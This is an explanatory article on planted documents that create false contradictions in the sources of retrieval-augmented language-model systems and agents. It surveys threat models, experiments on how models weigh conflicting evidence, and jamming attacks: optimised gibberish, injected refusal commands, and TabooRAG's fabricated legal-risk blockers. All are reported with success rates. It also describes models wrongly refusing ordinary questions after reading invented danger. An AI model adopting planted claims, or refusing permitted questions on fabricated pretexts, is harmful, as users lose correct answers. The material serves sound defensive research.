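# Conflicting evidence planted in the sources of retrieval-augmented language-model agents

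## How planted documents reach a retrieval-augmented agent

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text in reply to a question. The knowledge it gains from training is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. This knowledge ends at the date of training and excludes private records such as a company's files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes up for both gaps by fetching documents from a collection, called the corpus, and giving them to the model along with the question. The corpus can be anything from a company wiki to the open web.

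Corpora tend to have many authors, some of whom have an interest in what the system tells its users. An outsider who cannot alter the model may still be able to add a document, and often that document contradicts the others on the same subject. A contradiction between retrieved documents, or between them and the model's parametric knowledge, is called a knowledge conflict. If someone planted a document to create the contradiction, it is a manufactured conflict.

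Suppose a user asks a city's information assistant what year a local bridge opened. Three documents in the corpus, a council page, a newspaper archive and an engineering history, support the correct answer, X. Someone has planted a fourth document that either gives a different year, Y, or gives no year and warns against stating one, on the ground that the records are unreliable.

### From question to answer

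The system prepares the corpus in advance. An embedding model, E, turns each document into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When a question q arrives, E turns it into a vector as well. A similarity function σ, commonly the cosine of the angle between two vectors, scores every document against the question, and the retriever R keeps the k documents with the highest scores. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write this step for a corpus D of N documents as

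R(q, D) = Top_k { σ(E(q), E(D_i)) : i = 1, …, N }

The language model F then receives the question, the retrieved documents and an instruction prompt P, and produces the answer y:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Neither formula contains a term for source reliability, the probability that what a source reports is true. The score measures how closely a document resembles the question, so a planted document about the bridge's opening can score as high as the council's page. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) tested planted documents on systems of this basic design that fetch five documents per question. The retriever returned the planted document for over 97 per cent of the targeted questions and never for unrelated ones.

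Working systems often also split long documents into passages before embedding them (chunking) and use a second model to rescore the retrieved passages and drop the weakest (reranking). *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) notes that earlier attack research mostly targeted the similarity score, although a planted passage must also survive chunking and reranking to influence an answer. Success rates from the two-formula pipeline may therefore overstate how well the same documents would work in a system with more stages.

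All of this happens once per question, whereas an agent controls the search as it works. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the agent as deciding when, what and how to retrieve in the middle of its reasoning. Developers can buy both designs. Microsoft offers one web search mode that forwards the user's question to the search tool and bases the reply on the top-ranked sources, and another in which a reasoning model manages the search. OpenAI's web search tool can run a search, open a page and find text within a page. Deep research agents go further, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) defines them as systems that combine planning, many rounds of retrieval, tool use and the synthesis of evidence.

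A single-pass system has to answer the bridge question from the four documents it retrieved, which split three to one. An agent can notice the split and write a new query to find a fifth document or the publisher of the dissenting one. But each further search may also return planted material, and the agent alone decides when it has seen enough. The agent also writes its own queries, so it is harder for the planter to predict their wording.

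### Who can plant a document, and with what knowledge

Shafran and colleagues list web pages, Wikipedia, Reddit forums, social media, review sites and a company's stored customer feedback as places where an attacker could plant documents. They suggest that a business owner might want to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries, a person might want to hide a criminal record, and an employee might want to hide complaints. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) counts anyone who can edit a shared wiki page as a potential attacker, even without insider access. *DenialRAG* (2026) adds outsiders who use search-engine optimisation to raise a page's ranking, as well as insiders and third parties who contribute to company knowledge bases.

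Not every corpus is open in this way. *ToxicRAG* (2026) explicitly does not address whether any particular deployment gives an attacker write access, and the same caveat applies to most laboratory work on the subject. The experiments measure what happens once a planted document is in the corpus, but not how often such documents get in, which is harder to study.

Security researchers state their assumptions in a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Tran and colleagues define insert-only access to the corpus as the ability to add documents but not to read or delete existing ones. An attacker with black-box access to the retriever or the language model sees only its inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access knows its internal parameters and can use them to calculate what text will score highly. Realistic threat models commonly combine insert-only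 and black-box access. Black-box attackers still differ considerably in what they know. At the low end, the attacker in *MIRAGE* (2025) does not even know which topics users will ask about.

| Threat model | Documents planted | Knows the targeted question | Sees the system's replies while preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | One, which the attacker can keep editing | Yes, word for word | Yes |
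| *ToxicRAG* | One per question | Yes | No |
| *DenialRAG* | Exactly one | Yes | No |
| *TriShieldRAG* | A bounded number | Yes | No |
| *MIRAGE* | One | No | No |

Assuming that the attacker knows the exact question is a strong assumption. Shafran and colleagues defend it by pointing to predictable uses, such as standardised questionnaires or systems with a fixed set of built-in phrasings. It is more plausible for a compliance department than for members of the public typing their own questions into a search box.

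If more than half of the k documents a retriever returns are planted, any method that goes by the number of agreeing sources will choose the answer they support. With k = 5, three planted documents are enough. A single planted document is less conspicuous than several (a burst of fake reviews from new accounts is easy to spot), but it leaves the attacker outnumbered. In the bridge case, three documents support the truth and one contradicts it. If the model still gives the planted answer, the reason must be how it weighs the documents.

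### Evidence and instructions

A planted document can influence the model through evidence or through instructions. Evidence is a claim about the bridge, or about the state of the records, which the model considers along with the other claims. Instructions are text addressed to the model, telling it to disregard its task and do something else. Planting instructions is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives inside a retrieved document. Shafran and colleagues class all poisoning of a RAG corpus as indirect prompt injection, but Tran and colleagues keep the term for documents that carry instructions and treat misleading evidence as a separate mechanism.

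The narrower usage is preferable here because planted commands and planted evidence exploit different weaknesses. A model that obeys a command in a retrieved document is treating data as instructions, and a developer could in principle train it never to do so. No similar rule would work for evidence, because the purpose of retrieval is to let the model use what documents claim, and a model that ignored every document that conflicted with the rest would also ignore corrections. The warning in the bridge case counts as evidence as long as it claims that the records are unreliable and leaves the conclusion to the model.

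### Two kinds of conflict

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, distinguish conflict among the documents, conflict between the documents and the model's parametric knowledge, and conflict within that knowledge, as when a model answers a reworded question differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, give an example of conflict among documents in which a search for the recommended intake of vitamin D may return a 2010 guideline of 400 international units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800. To detect conflict between the documents and the model's knowledge, their system asks the model the question with and without the documents and compares the answers. This check was right 81 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 questions.

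The bridge question can involve both kinds at once. The planted document contradicts three others, and if the model learned X in training, the document also contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is then a fourth source supporting X. For an obscure bridge or a company's internal records, the model can draw only on the documents.

When the two answers in the *ConflictRAG* check differ, the system uses the one from the retrieved documents. This is sensible if the model's knowledge is out of date but harmful if the documents are false. Xu and colleagues see the same difficulty across the field, where some methods train or prompt models to be faithful to the documents and others to be faithful to memory. They see these aims as contradictory because neither takes into account why the conflict arose.

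### Five causes, and the reply that suits each

Retrieved documents can conflict without any of them being wrong if the question is ambiguous. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the RAMDocs dataset, uses the example of a question about Michael Jordan's birth year. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. Both are right, and a good reply gives both years and says which person each refers to. A third document gives 1998, which is false, and a good reply leaves it out.

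When one source is outdated, the reply should follow the newer one, as with the vitamin D guideline, and perhaps note that the advice has changed. When sources honestly disagree, the reply should set out the dispute neutrally without picking a winner. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, on which there are sources on both sides. When a source is wrong, the reply should discard it. The paper's example is the release date of a television season, which one page gives as 30 May 2017 instead of 4 April. That page probably confused the release date with the date the season ended, which another page gives as 30 May.

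Cattan and colleagues classify that slip as misinformation, a category that also includes deliberate falsehoods. For a single question, the agent should treat both the same way, disregarding the bad source and answering from the good ones. But accidental errors are random, and more searching will usually expose them. Someone who plants a falsehood has chosen the question and the claim, may have planted more than one copy, and benefits from the doubt it creates even if nobody believes it.

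Planting is also hard to recognise because a planted document can look like the result of any of the other causes. Suppose a planted document gives Y as the year for the bridge. If the model treats it as describing a second bridge of the same name, it will offer both years. If it treats the document as a later correction, it will answer Y. If it treats the conflict as a dispute among historians, it will present both sides, and if it treats Y as a slip, it will answer X. Only the last reply serves the user, although each of the others would be correct if the conflict had the cause the model assumed.

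Training on honest sources gives a model little basis for detecting planted documents. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with their Google search results and had expert annotators label each one. The sources diverged in 297 cases: 115 involved complementary answers, 115 conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 outdated information, and only 5 misinformation. A system tuned on cases like these would learn to treat nearly all disagreement as innocent. The figures don't estimate how common each cause is on the web, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, and they suspect that search engines had already demoted much of the false material.

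Two models that handle outdated facts about equally well can differ by more than twenty percentage points on misinformation like that found in planted documents. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,781 conflicts of six types, including misinformation written with GPT-5's help in the style of scientific evidence. On conflicts caused by outdated facts, GPT-5 answered 68.0 per cent correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7 per cent. On misinformation, GPT-5 scored 61.5 per cent and Gemini 38.6 per cent. Both models date from 2025 and have successors.

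### Outcomes and how to count them

Faced with the four documents about the bridge, a system can reply in five ways:

- Correct answer: the reply gives X.
- Both answers presented: the reply gives X and Y, with or without their sources, and does not choose.
- Hedge: the reply expresses doubt about the year without openly declining to answer. A hedge that commits to nothing useful, however fluent, is a soft failure.
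- Refusal: the reply openly declines to give a year.
- Deference: the reply gives Y as the answer although better evidence for X is available.

Jamming is planting a document that makes a system refuse to answer, and the planted document is called a blocker document. Shafran and colleagues distinguish three reasons a jammed system may decline: too little information, a risk of harm, or a risk of spreading falsehood. They consider refusal stealthier than a wrong answer, because language models routinely decline questions and a refusal contains no claim that anyone could check. A user who is told that the answer is uncertain has little to look up and may well stop there.

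The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the planted document has its intended effect. To credit the effect to the document, an experimenter compares the answer from the clean corpus with the answer from the same corpus after the addition; a question that the system already declined beforehand proves nothing. The rate also has two factors, since the document must first reach the model and then sway it:

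attack success rate = P(retrieved) × P(intended effect, given retrieval)

If the retriever returns the planted document for 97 per cent of questions and the document sways the model in 40 per cent of those cases, it sways the model on about 39 per cent of all questions. An experiment that gives the documents directly to the model measures only the 40 per cent figure.

Because the measure depends on what the attacker intended, it can miss other damage. Suppose a system answers 100 questions correctly before the planting. Afterwards it answers 50 correctly, defers on 30 and refuses 20. The success rate is 30 per cent for an attacker who wanted Y and 20 per cent for one who wanted refusals, but users have lost half of their correct answers. A defence that turned all 30 deferrals into refusals would reduce the first attacker's rate to zero without giving any more users the right year.

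## Experiments on how models answer when documents disagree

Since 2021, researchers have studied how models answer when documents disagree, for example when three documents give X for the bridge and one gives Y. The researchers write the contradictions themselves and give them directly to the model. None of these experiments includes an attacker.

The experiments measure which claim the model gives as its answer, whether its reply tells the user that the documents disagree, and whether its confidence falls. Papers often treat one of these measures as a sign of the others, but one does not necessarily indicate the others. If three documents support X and a fourth supports Y, the model can answer Y and mention that the other three support X, or answer X without mentioning Y. In either case, it may be as confident as if all four had agreed.

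### Swapped names and false values

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started from questions that a model answered correctly from a passage. They replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same type, so that the United States, for example, declared war in 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany. They then counted how often the model gave the original answer (p_o) and how often the substitute (p_s), and defined a memorisation ratio:

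M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

A ratio near 1 means that the model answers from parametric knowledge, and a ratio near 0 means that it follows the passage. The models were versions of the language model T5, fine-tuned to answer questions. They rarely gave the substitute in more than half of cases. Models trained on one dataset went back to the original answer in up to 20 per cent of cases, and models trained on another in up to 75 per cent. They often gave a third answer, which was usually wrong. On questions like those in training, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent in the smallest model to at least 50 per cent in the largest. The models were least likely to give absurd substitutes. When a word replaced a number, the model kept its original answer at least 83 per cent of the time on questions like those in training.

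Longpre and colleagues treated reliance on memory as the problem to fix. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the memorization ratio on familiar questions from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. A model trained this way will also follow a planted passage more readily.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models up to a hundred passages and found that the best-performing ones relied mostly on the passages. The two results are compatible, since both teams found that retrieval quality affects which kind of knowledge a model uses. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that when Chen and colleagues altered some passages in this experiment so that they no longer supported an answer, the models largely ignored the change and still gave a name that appeared in them.

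Swapping a name in a passage can make it read oddly, so *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) instead used whole, coherent passages that argue for the false answer. Models readily accepted such a passage when it was the only evidence. When they also had passages supporting the answer they already held, they leaned towards that answer, a pattern that *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls confirmation bias. The models also tended to favour the answer that most passages supported.

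*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) investigated which features of real web pages persuade a model when the pages disagree. For each controversial question, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, the model received one paragraph for yes and one for no, in both orders, and the researchers recorded which side its answer took. Relevance to the question mattered a good deal, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which human readers look for, made little difference. The model's direct ratings of how convincing a paragraph was hardly correlated with its choices, so they could not replace this test.

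*ClashEval* (2024) varied how wrong the document was, from slight errors to blatant ones. The further a false value was from the true one, the less often models adopted it. A model would therefore be more likely to adopt a false opening year for the bridge if it were off by a few years than by a century. The study also compared cases where only the document was wrong with cases where only the model's prior answer was wrong.

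| Model | Followed the document when only the document was wrong | Followed the document when only the prior answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o adopted errors about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore resist false documents without losing its ability to learn from true ones, at least when it already knows the right answer.

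These models date from 2024 and earlier, but newer ones still adopt false claims from documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on professional-level questions in psychology, economics and health. It kept only the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time without documents, then added a document defending a wrong answer. The models usually adopted the wrong answer. They also usually adopted the counter-evidence from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. A third dataset, whose claims are overtly false, was the only one on which they mostly resisted. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often.

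### Preferences among sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) varied who makes a claim, whereas all the work above varied the claim itself or how the document argues for it. To rule out answers from parametric knowledge, the study used 373 fictional entities, including people, buildings and organisations. It changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible value, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The tables were attributed to four types of invented source: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

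Thirteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two values, labelled A and B. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each label, first without sources and then with them, and defined source preference as the difference:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

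If a model gives answer A a probability of 50 per cent without sources and 70 per cent when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Many models favour a table because of its position, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders.

All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. When both claims had sources, the overall ranking was government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also favored newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers, but an individual's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects. The ranking held when the researchers reworded the instructions and added an option to abstain.

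Models do not reliably describe these preferences. When they were asked directly which of two sources was more credible, their answers mostly matched their earlier choices, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the answers reversed a significant preference. To learn how a system will treat a source, developers should therefore test the system on conflicting claims.

### Repetition

A preference for official sources should protect against planted documents, since most of them come from people without official standing. Schuster and colleagues tested how firm this preference is by presenting one government table alongside a contradictory claim from social media. They strengthened the social media claim in three ways.

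| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Every model preferred the social media claim in both arrangements with a duplicated table. When two users were listed above a single table, the models still preferred the government's claim. The second user was nominally a second witness, but adding one without adding text hardly changed the models' preference. A second copy from the same user reversed it, even though the copy added no evidence. The models were responding to the amount of repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. Repetition swayed them even when the repeated claim had no source, and its effect was strongest when neither claim had one.

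An instruction to assess the credibility of sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore retrained a model. They kept a frozen copy of it as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. The training minimises

L = λ · D(T_once ‖ S_once) + (1 − λ) · D(T_once ‖ S_repeated), with λ = 0.2

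D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. T_once is the teacher's answer when each table appears once, S_once is the student's answer to the same prompt, and S_repeated is the student's answer when a table is repeated. The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing is repeated. The second term, which has four times the weight, trains the student to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher did without the repetition. A short further stage used only the first term, to preserve the original preferences.

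The researchers trained the student model on newspaper and individual sources, then tested it on government and social media sources that were not in its training. The test added an instruction to consider credibility. When government claims competed with unattributed ones, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for government, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When government claims competed with social media claims, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3 per cent, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

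These figures come from one small model, Gemma-3-4B, so they show that training can reduce repetition bias but not how well it would work in a large model. The repeated tables were also exact copies, and Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates from the corpus would have solved the problem in their setting. Copies on the web are reworded or partial, which makes them harder to remove, and the study did not test whether the retrained model would resist them.

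### The first document

The order of the documents affects a model's reply, as does their number. In a study of six types of conflict, Yang and colleagues measured how much each document contributed to a reply. They used Shapley values, which average the change in the reply's likelihood when a document is added to each possible combination of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first document accounted for 69 per cent of the total in questions about different people or places with the same name. An even split would have given it about a third, since those questions came with about three documents on average. For differing viewpoints, the first document's share was 35 per cent, against about 22 per cent for an even split. All seven models tested favoured the first document, and putting the documents in random order did not remove the bias.

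Since retrievers usually list the best match first, a planted document that closely resembles the question may both enter the top k and take the most influential position. However, the shares come from summarising tasks in which every document was legitimate, so they don't establish that a false document gains as much from coming first.

In the same study, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations whether its documents conflicted. For most types of conflict, the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a conflicting case above a consistent one, exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later layers. The activations thus contained information about the conflict even when the model answered badly. When the researchers shifted the activations towards an even weighting of the documents, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on misinformation rose from 27.5 to 35.4 per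 cent. The gain suggests that uneven weighting causes some of the errors, though most remained.

### Whether the reply admits the disagreement

A user can only benefit from what reaches the reply. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, proposed a way to measure disclosure. A language model splits the reply into single claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) is the share of conflicted claims in the reply. ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) measures how much of the evidence is against the reply, by averaging over its claims

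|D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

where D⁺ is the set of supporting documents and D⁻ the set of contradicting ones. Lower is better on both measures.

In the bridge case, three documents support the plain answer X and one contradicts it, so X has a CS-R of 0.25, while the plain answer Y scores 0.75. On CS-C both count as fully conflicted. A sentence saying that most sources give X but one gives Y would score 0 on both measures, because the method counts a document as supporting a claim if it supports part of it. An answer therefore scores better if it mentions the disagreement, whatever the quality of the dissenting source. That is reasonable for an honest dispute, but when the dissenting document is planted, a correct answer scores worse for leaving out a falsehood. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents as equally reliable.

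In one experiment, three models wrote short reports on 100 controversial subjects using documents that disagreed. About half the claims in the reports were conflicted, and telling the models to be balanced barely helped.

| Model | CS-C, no instruction on conflict | CS-C, brief instruction to hedge | CS-C, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
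| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The scoring method may partly explain the small gains. Detailed rules encourage a model to write that source A reports one thing and source B another. A reader would find that passage balanced, but the scoring splits it into two one-sided claims, each contradicted by a document. The results therefore don't show whether the instructions failed or the scoring missed their effect.

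Pointing out a detected conflict and asking for a new answer raised the accuracy of four models by one to four percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around misleading answers. But one model gave up a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it. Someone who plants several documents tries to create this same situation.

Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply flagged the conflict between the document and what the tested model knew. Only about a third of replies did. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, the working text that a model produces before its reply, than in the reply itself. Chat products often hide that text by default, so users would not see a conflict noted only there. Claude flagged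 conflicts more often in its replies than in its reasoning.

In every model, replies that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, which may explain why papers combine the two measurements. But Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and still adopted the false claim. Such a reply at least gives the user a reason to check, unlike one that adopts the claim without mentioning the conflict.

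When Luo and colleagues embedded the false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, which users most needed them to flag. Higher stakes made little difference to how often the models flagged a document. When documents were more formal, the replies were also less clear about which statements came from the document and which from the model.

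### Whether confidence falls

A system could in principle use low confidence as a warning and decline to answer. Confidence here may mean the probability a model assigns to its answer or the level it reports when asked. An ordinary user can see only the reported level.

Longpre and colleagues compared the probability of a model's answer before and after they swapped the name in a passage. Confidence was higher on the original passage in 64 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the set of questions. The figure would be about 50 per cent if the swap had no effect, so confidence gave a modest signal of the swap. The figure was only 52 per cent when the correct answer had not appeared in training and the model adopted the substitute, which are the cases that matter most for planted documents.

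Chen and colleagues found that contradictions also had little effect when models were given many passages, changing their confidence "only marginally", a trend they called troubling. They responded by training models not to present a single answer when the passages offered conflicting ones. This is sensible if the sources were written in good faith, but one planted contradiction might be enough to make a model withhold an answer.

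*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence under most ways of measuring it, although such evidence gives no reason for doubt. The models' confidence also failed to reflect when evidence was unreliable.

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether models abstain when given two equally plausible claims with no sources. A well-calibrated model should pick the option "Can't be answered", since it has no basis for preferring either claim. Eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10 per cent, and only one, Qwen2.5-32B, gave it more than half. Naming the sources changed this very little for most models. A firm choice in these experiments is therefore poor evidence that the model had grounds for it.

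### What synthetic contradictions leave out

Researchers write their own contradictions so that they know which claim is false and can change one thing at a time. However, these synthetic conflicts have different causes from real ones. Real conflicts often arise because information has been updated, according to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), or because different subjects share a name, as in the Wikipedia passages collected for *Who's Who* (2024). In tests that swap one name in a document for another, the altered document is always wrong, so a model that often adopts its claim seems gullible, even though the same tendency would help users if the document contained a genuine update.

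Synthetic tests also don't measure how often conflicts occur. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu and colleagues found that retrieval returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question was unambiguous. That figure covers all kinds of disagreement, so it doesn't show how often conflicting evidence is planted.

Who wrote the documents may matter too. Luo and colleagues had a language model write their documents and other models rate how plausible they were, without checking the ratings with experts. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred text written by language models to retrieved text. If that holds generally, machine-written contradictions will persuade models more than the average human-written page does. Such contradictions are a fair model of evidence planted by someone using the same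 tools, but they poorly represent an old web page that contains a mistake.

The ranking of sources comes from an especially simple setting, in which the institutions were invented, tables replaced prose, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning. Real sources have reputations that depend on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas the models usually rank newspapers above individuals. Schuster and colleagues also studied only English, with American names and newspaper titles.

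The benchmark labels used to judge answers can also be wrong. When Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their method disagreed with the benchmark's labels, 28 of the labels were wrong or unreliable, some because the answer had gone out of date. Experiments with a fixed set of documents also don't measure what a document's author might achieve by revising the text after each of the model's replies.

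## Experiments that plant documents to make a system refuse or hedge

An attacker who plants a document may be able to submit a draft, read the system's reply and revise the draft. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could do this and aimed to keep the system from answering.

A blocker document can make information seem missing, make an answer seem dangerous, or make the sources seem to contradict each other. Only the last involves a knowledge conflict. Most blockers that researchers have tried rely on danger or missing information, or on text that gives no intelligible reason, so most published jamming rates do not measure the effect of contradiction.

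### One blocker among five documents

Shafran and colleagues built RAG systems from six open-weight models and two retrievers. They drew 100 questions each from Natural Questions, with a corpus of over 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS MARCO, with over 8.8 million web documents. The systems fetched five documents per question, so a retrieved blocker appeared alongside four ordinary ones. The researchers instructed the model to use only the retrieved documents and to reply "I don't know" if they did not contain enough information. That probably made refusal more likely than in a system whose model can also use its parametric knowledge.

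A question counted as jammed if the system answered it, rightly or wrongly, before the planting but not afterwards. The researchers discarded questions that the system already declined to answer, between 17 and 51 of the 100 from Natural Questions, depending on the model and retriever. They used GPT-4-Turbo to classify whether each reply answered the question, and its classifications matched a human reader's in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked.

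They needed a judge of this kind because the refusals varied so much. One system, asked how many seasons a television series had, discussed what its documents covered at some length before declining to give a number. On a standard similarity measure, this reply was much closer to the original answer than to the refusal the attacker wanted.

| Model | Jammed, Natural Questions | Jammed, MS MARCO |
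|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60–72% | 58–65% |
| Llama-2-13B | 52–60% | 51–57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59–73% | 44–54% |
| Vicuna-7B | 44–51% | 41–54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34–50% | 31–44% |
| Mistral-7B | 32–45% | 28–44% |

The ranges cover both retrievers and three wordings of the refusal that the attacker wanted. An automated search produced the blockers by revising each one over many rounds based on the system's replies. The results read as gibberish, but their content still mattered, since random words in place of the optimised text jammed only between 3 and 15 per cent of the questions. The loss of one good document explains little of the effect, because three of the models stopped answering at most 10 per cent of the questions when they received four clean documents and no blocker.

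Planting more blockers weakened the attack. With three per question instead of one, its success rate fell from 66 to 46 per cent on Llama-2-7B and from 47 to 28 per cent on Mistral. Shafran and colleagues suggest that blockers prepared separately have contradictory effects on the reply. Retrieving more clean documents also weakened the attack. Its success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 72 per cent with three retrieved documents to 26 per cent with ten, although on Llama-2-7B it fell only from 60 to 51 per cent.

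The researchers also tried two kinds of readable blocker. Documents that commanded the model to refuse jammed as many as 90 per cent of Natural Questions queries, but this method works only on models that obey instructions in retrieved text. Documents written by GPT-4-Turbo, most of which contained no command, jammed between 8 and 53 per cent.

Optimised blockers rarely worked on a model other than the one they were prepared for. Among the six models, blockers prepared on one jammed at most 19 per cent of questions on another. On eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they jammed at most 13 per cent. Blockers prepared directly against GPT-4o jammed one of ten questions, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

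These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest of the six models came out in July 2024 and the gibberish is easy to detect. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, averaged 291 for the blockers and 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording the user's question cut the jamming rate to between 2 and 16 per cent.

### Safety scores and resistance to jamming

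Shafran and colleagues argue that resistance to jamming is a separate safety property that existing benchmarks don't measure. They compared their results with DecodingTrust, a benchmark that scores models on toxicity, privacy, robustness and other qualities. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score but was the easiest to jam. It was also the least toxic, and a model trained to avoid toxic output may refuse whenever an answer might count as harmful.

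That comparison covers only three models, and one model's benchmark score came from a modified version. Llama-2-7B also ranked among the safest models on two other benchmarks, but the other models' rankings did not correspond to their resistance to jamming. In parts of a fourth benchmark, Llama-2-7B ranked as less safe than models that were harder to jam. The correlation therefore depends largely on Llama-2-7B, a cautious model from 2023.

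The effect of training against prompt injection, another kind of safety work, depended on the method. In a trial with 20 questions, StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, mostly raised the success rate of optimised blockers. On Mistral, the rate for one refusal wording rose from 25 to 65 per cent. SecAlign, which also trains the model away from undesired replies, lowered the rate to between 5 and 20 per cent on all three models tested. Safety training in general therefore doesn't make models easier to silence, but a readiness to refuse may, and an attacker could exploit it.

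### Invented danger

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026, later revised) describes TabooRAG, an attack that exploits models' readiness to refuse requests that seem risky. For each question, the attacker plants one readable document that presents the requested fact as risky to disclose, for example because it is legally protected. The document gives a fabricated reason to refuse but contains no instruction to do so, leaving the model to apply its own safety rules. It is therefore planted evidence rather than prompt injection in the narrower sense of that term.

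The trial covered nine models and 200 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one document). GPT-5.2 wrote the blockers. The researchers tested them on a stand-in system running DeepSeek-V3.2, then planted each one in the target system without having seen any of the target's replies. By contrast, the optimised blockers of Shafran and colleagues required an average of 3,913 model calls per question in this trial, many of them to the target.

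Li and colleagues also reran two other attacks from 2025. MutedRAG plants a harmful request so that the model's safeguards reject the whole prompt. The attack from the SafeRAG benchmark plants a warning that the retrieved material is distorted and tells the model to refuse. Both contain explicit instructions. To see how much each attack depended on such text, the researchers screened new documents with Prompt-Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting prompt injection, before they entered the corpus.

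The results for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions show the two factors in the attack success rate separately. The third column is the refusals divided by the share of blockers retrieved.

| Attack | Blocker retrieved | Refused, given retrieval | Refused overall | Refused overall, after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish | 96.3% | 22% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| MutedRAG | 94.4% | 6% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
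| SafeRAG warning | 36.1% | 69% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 82.4% | 93% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

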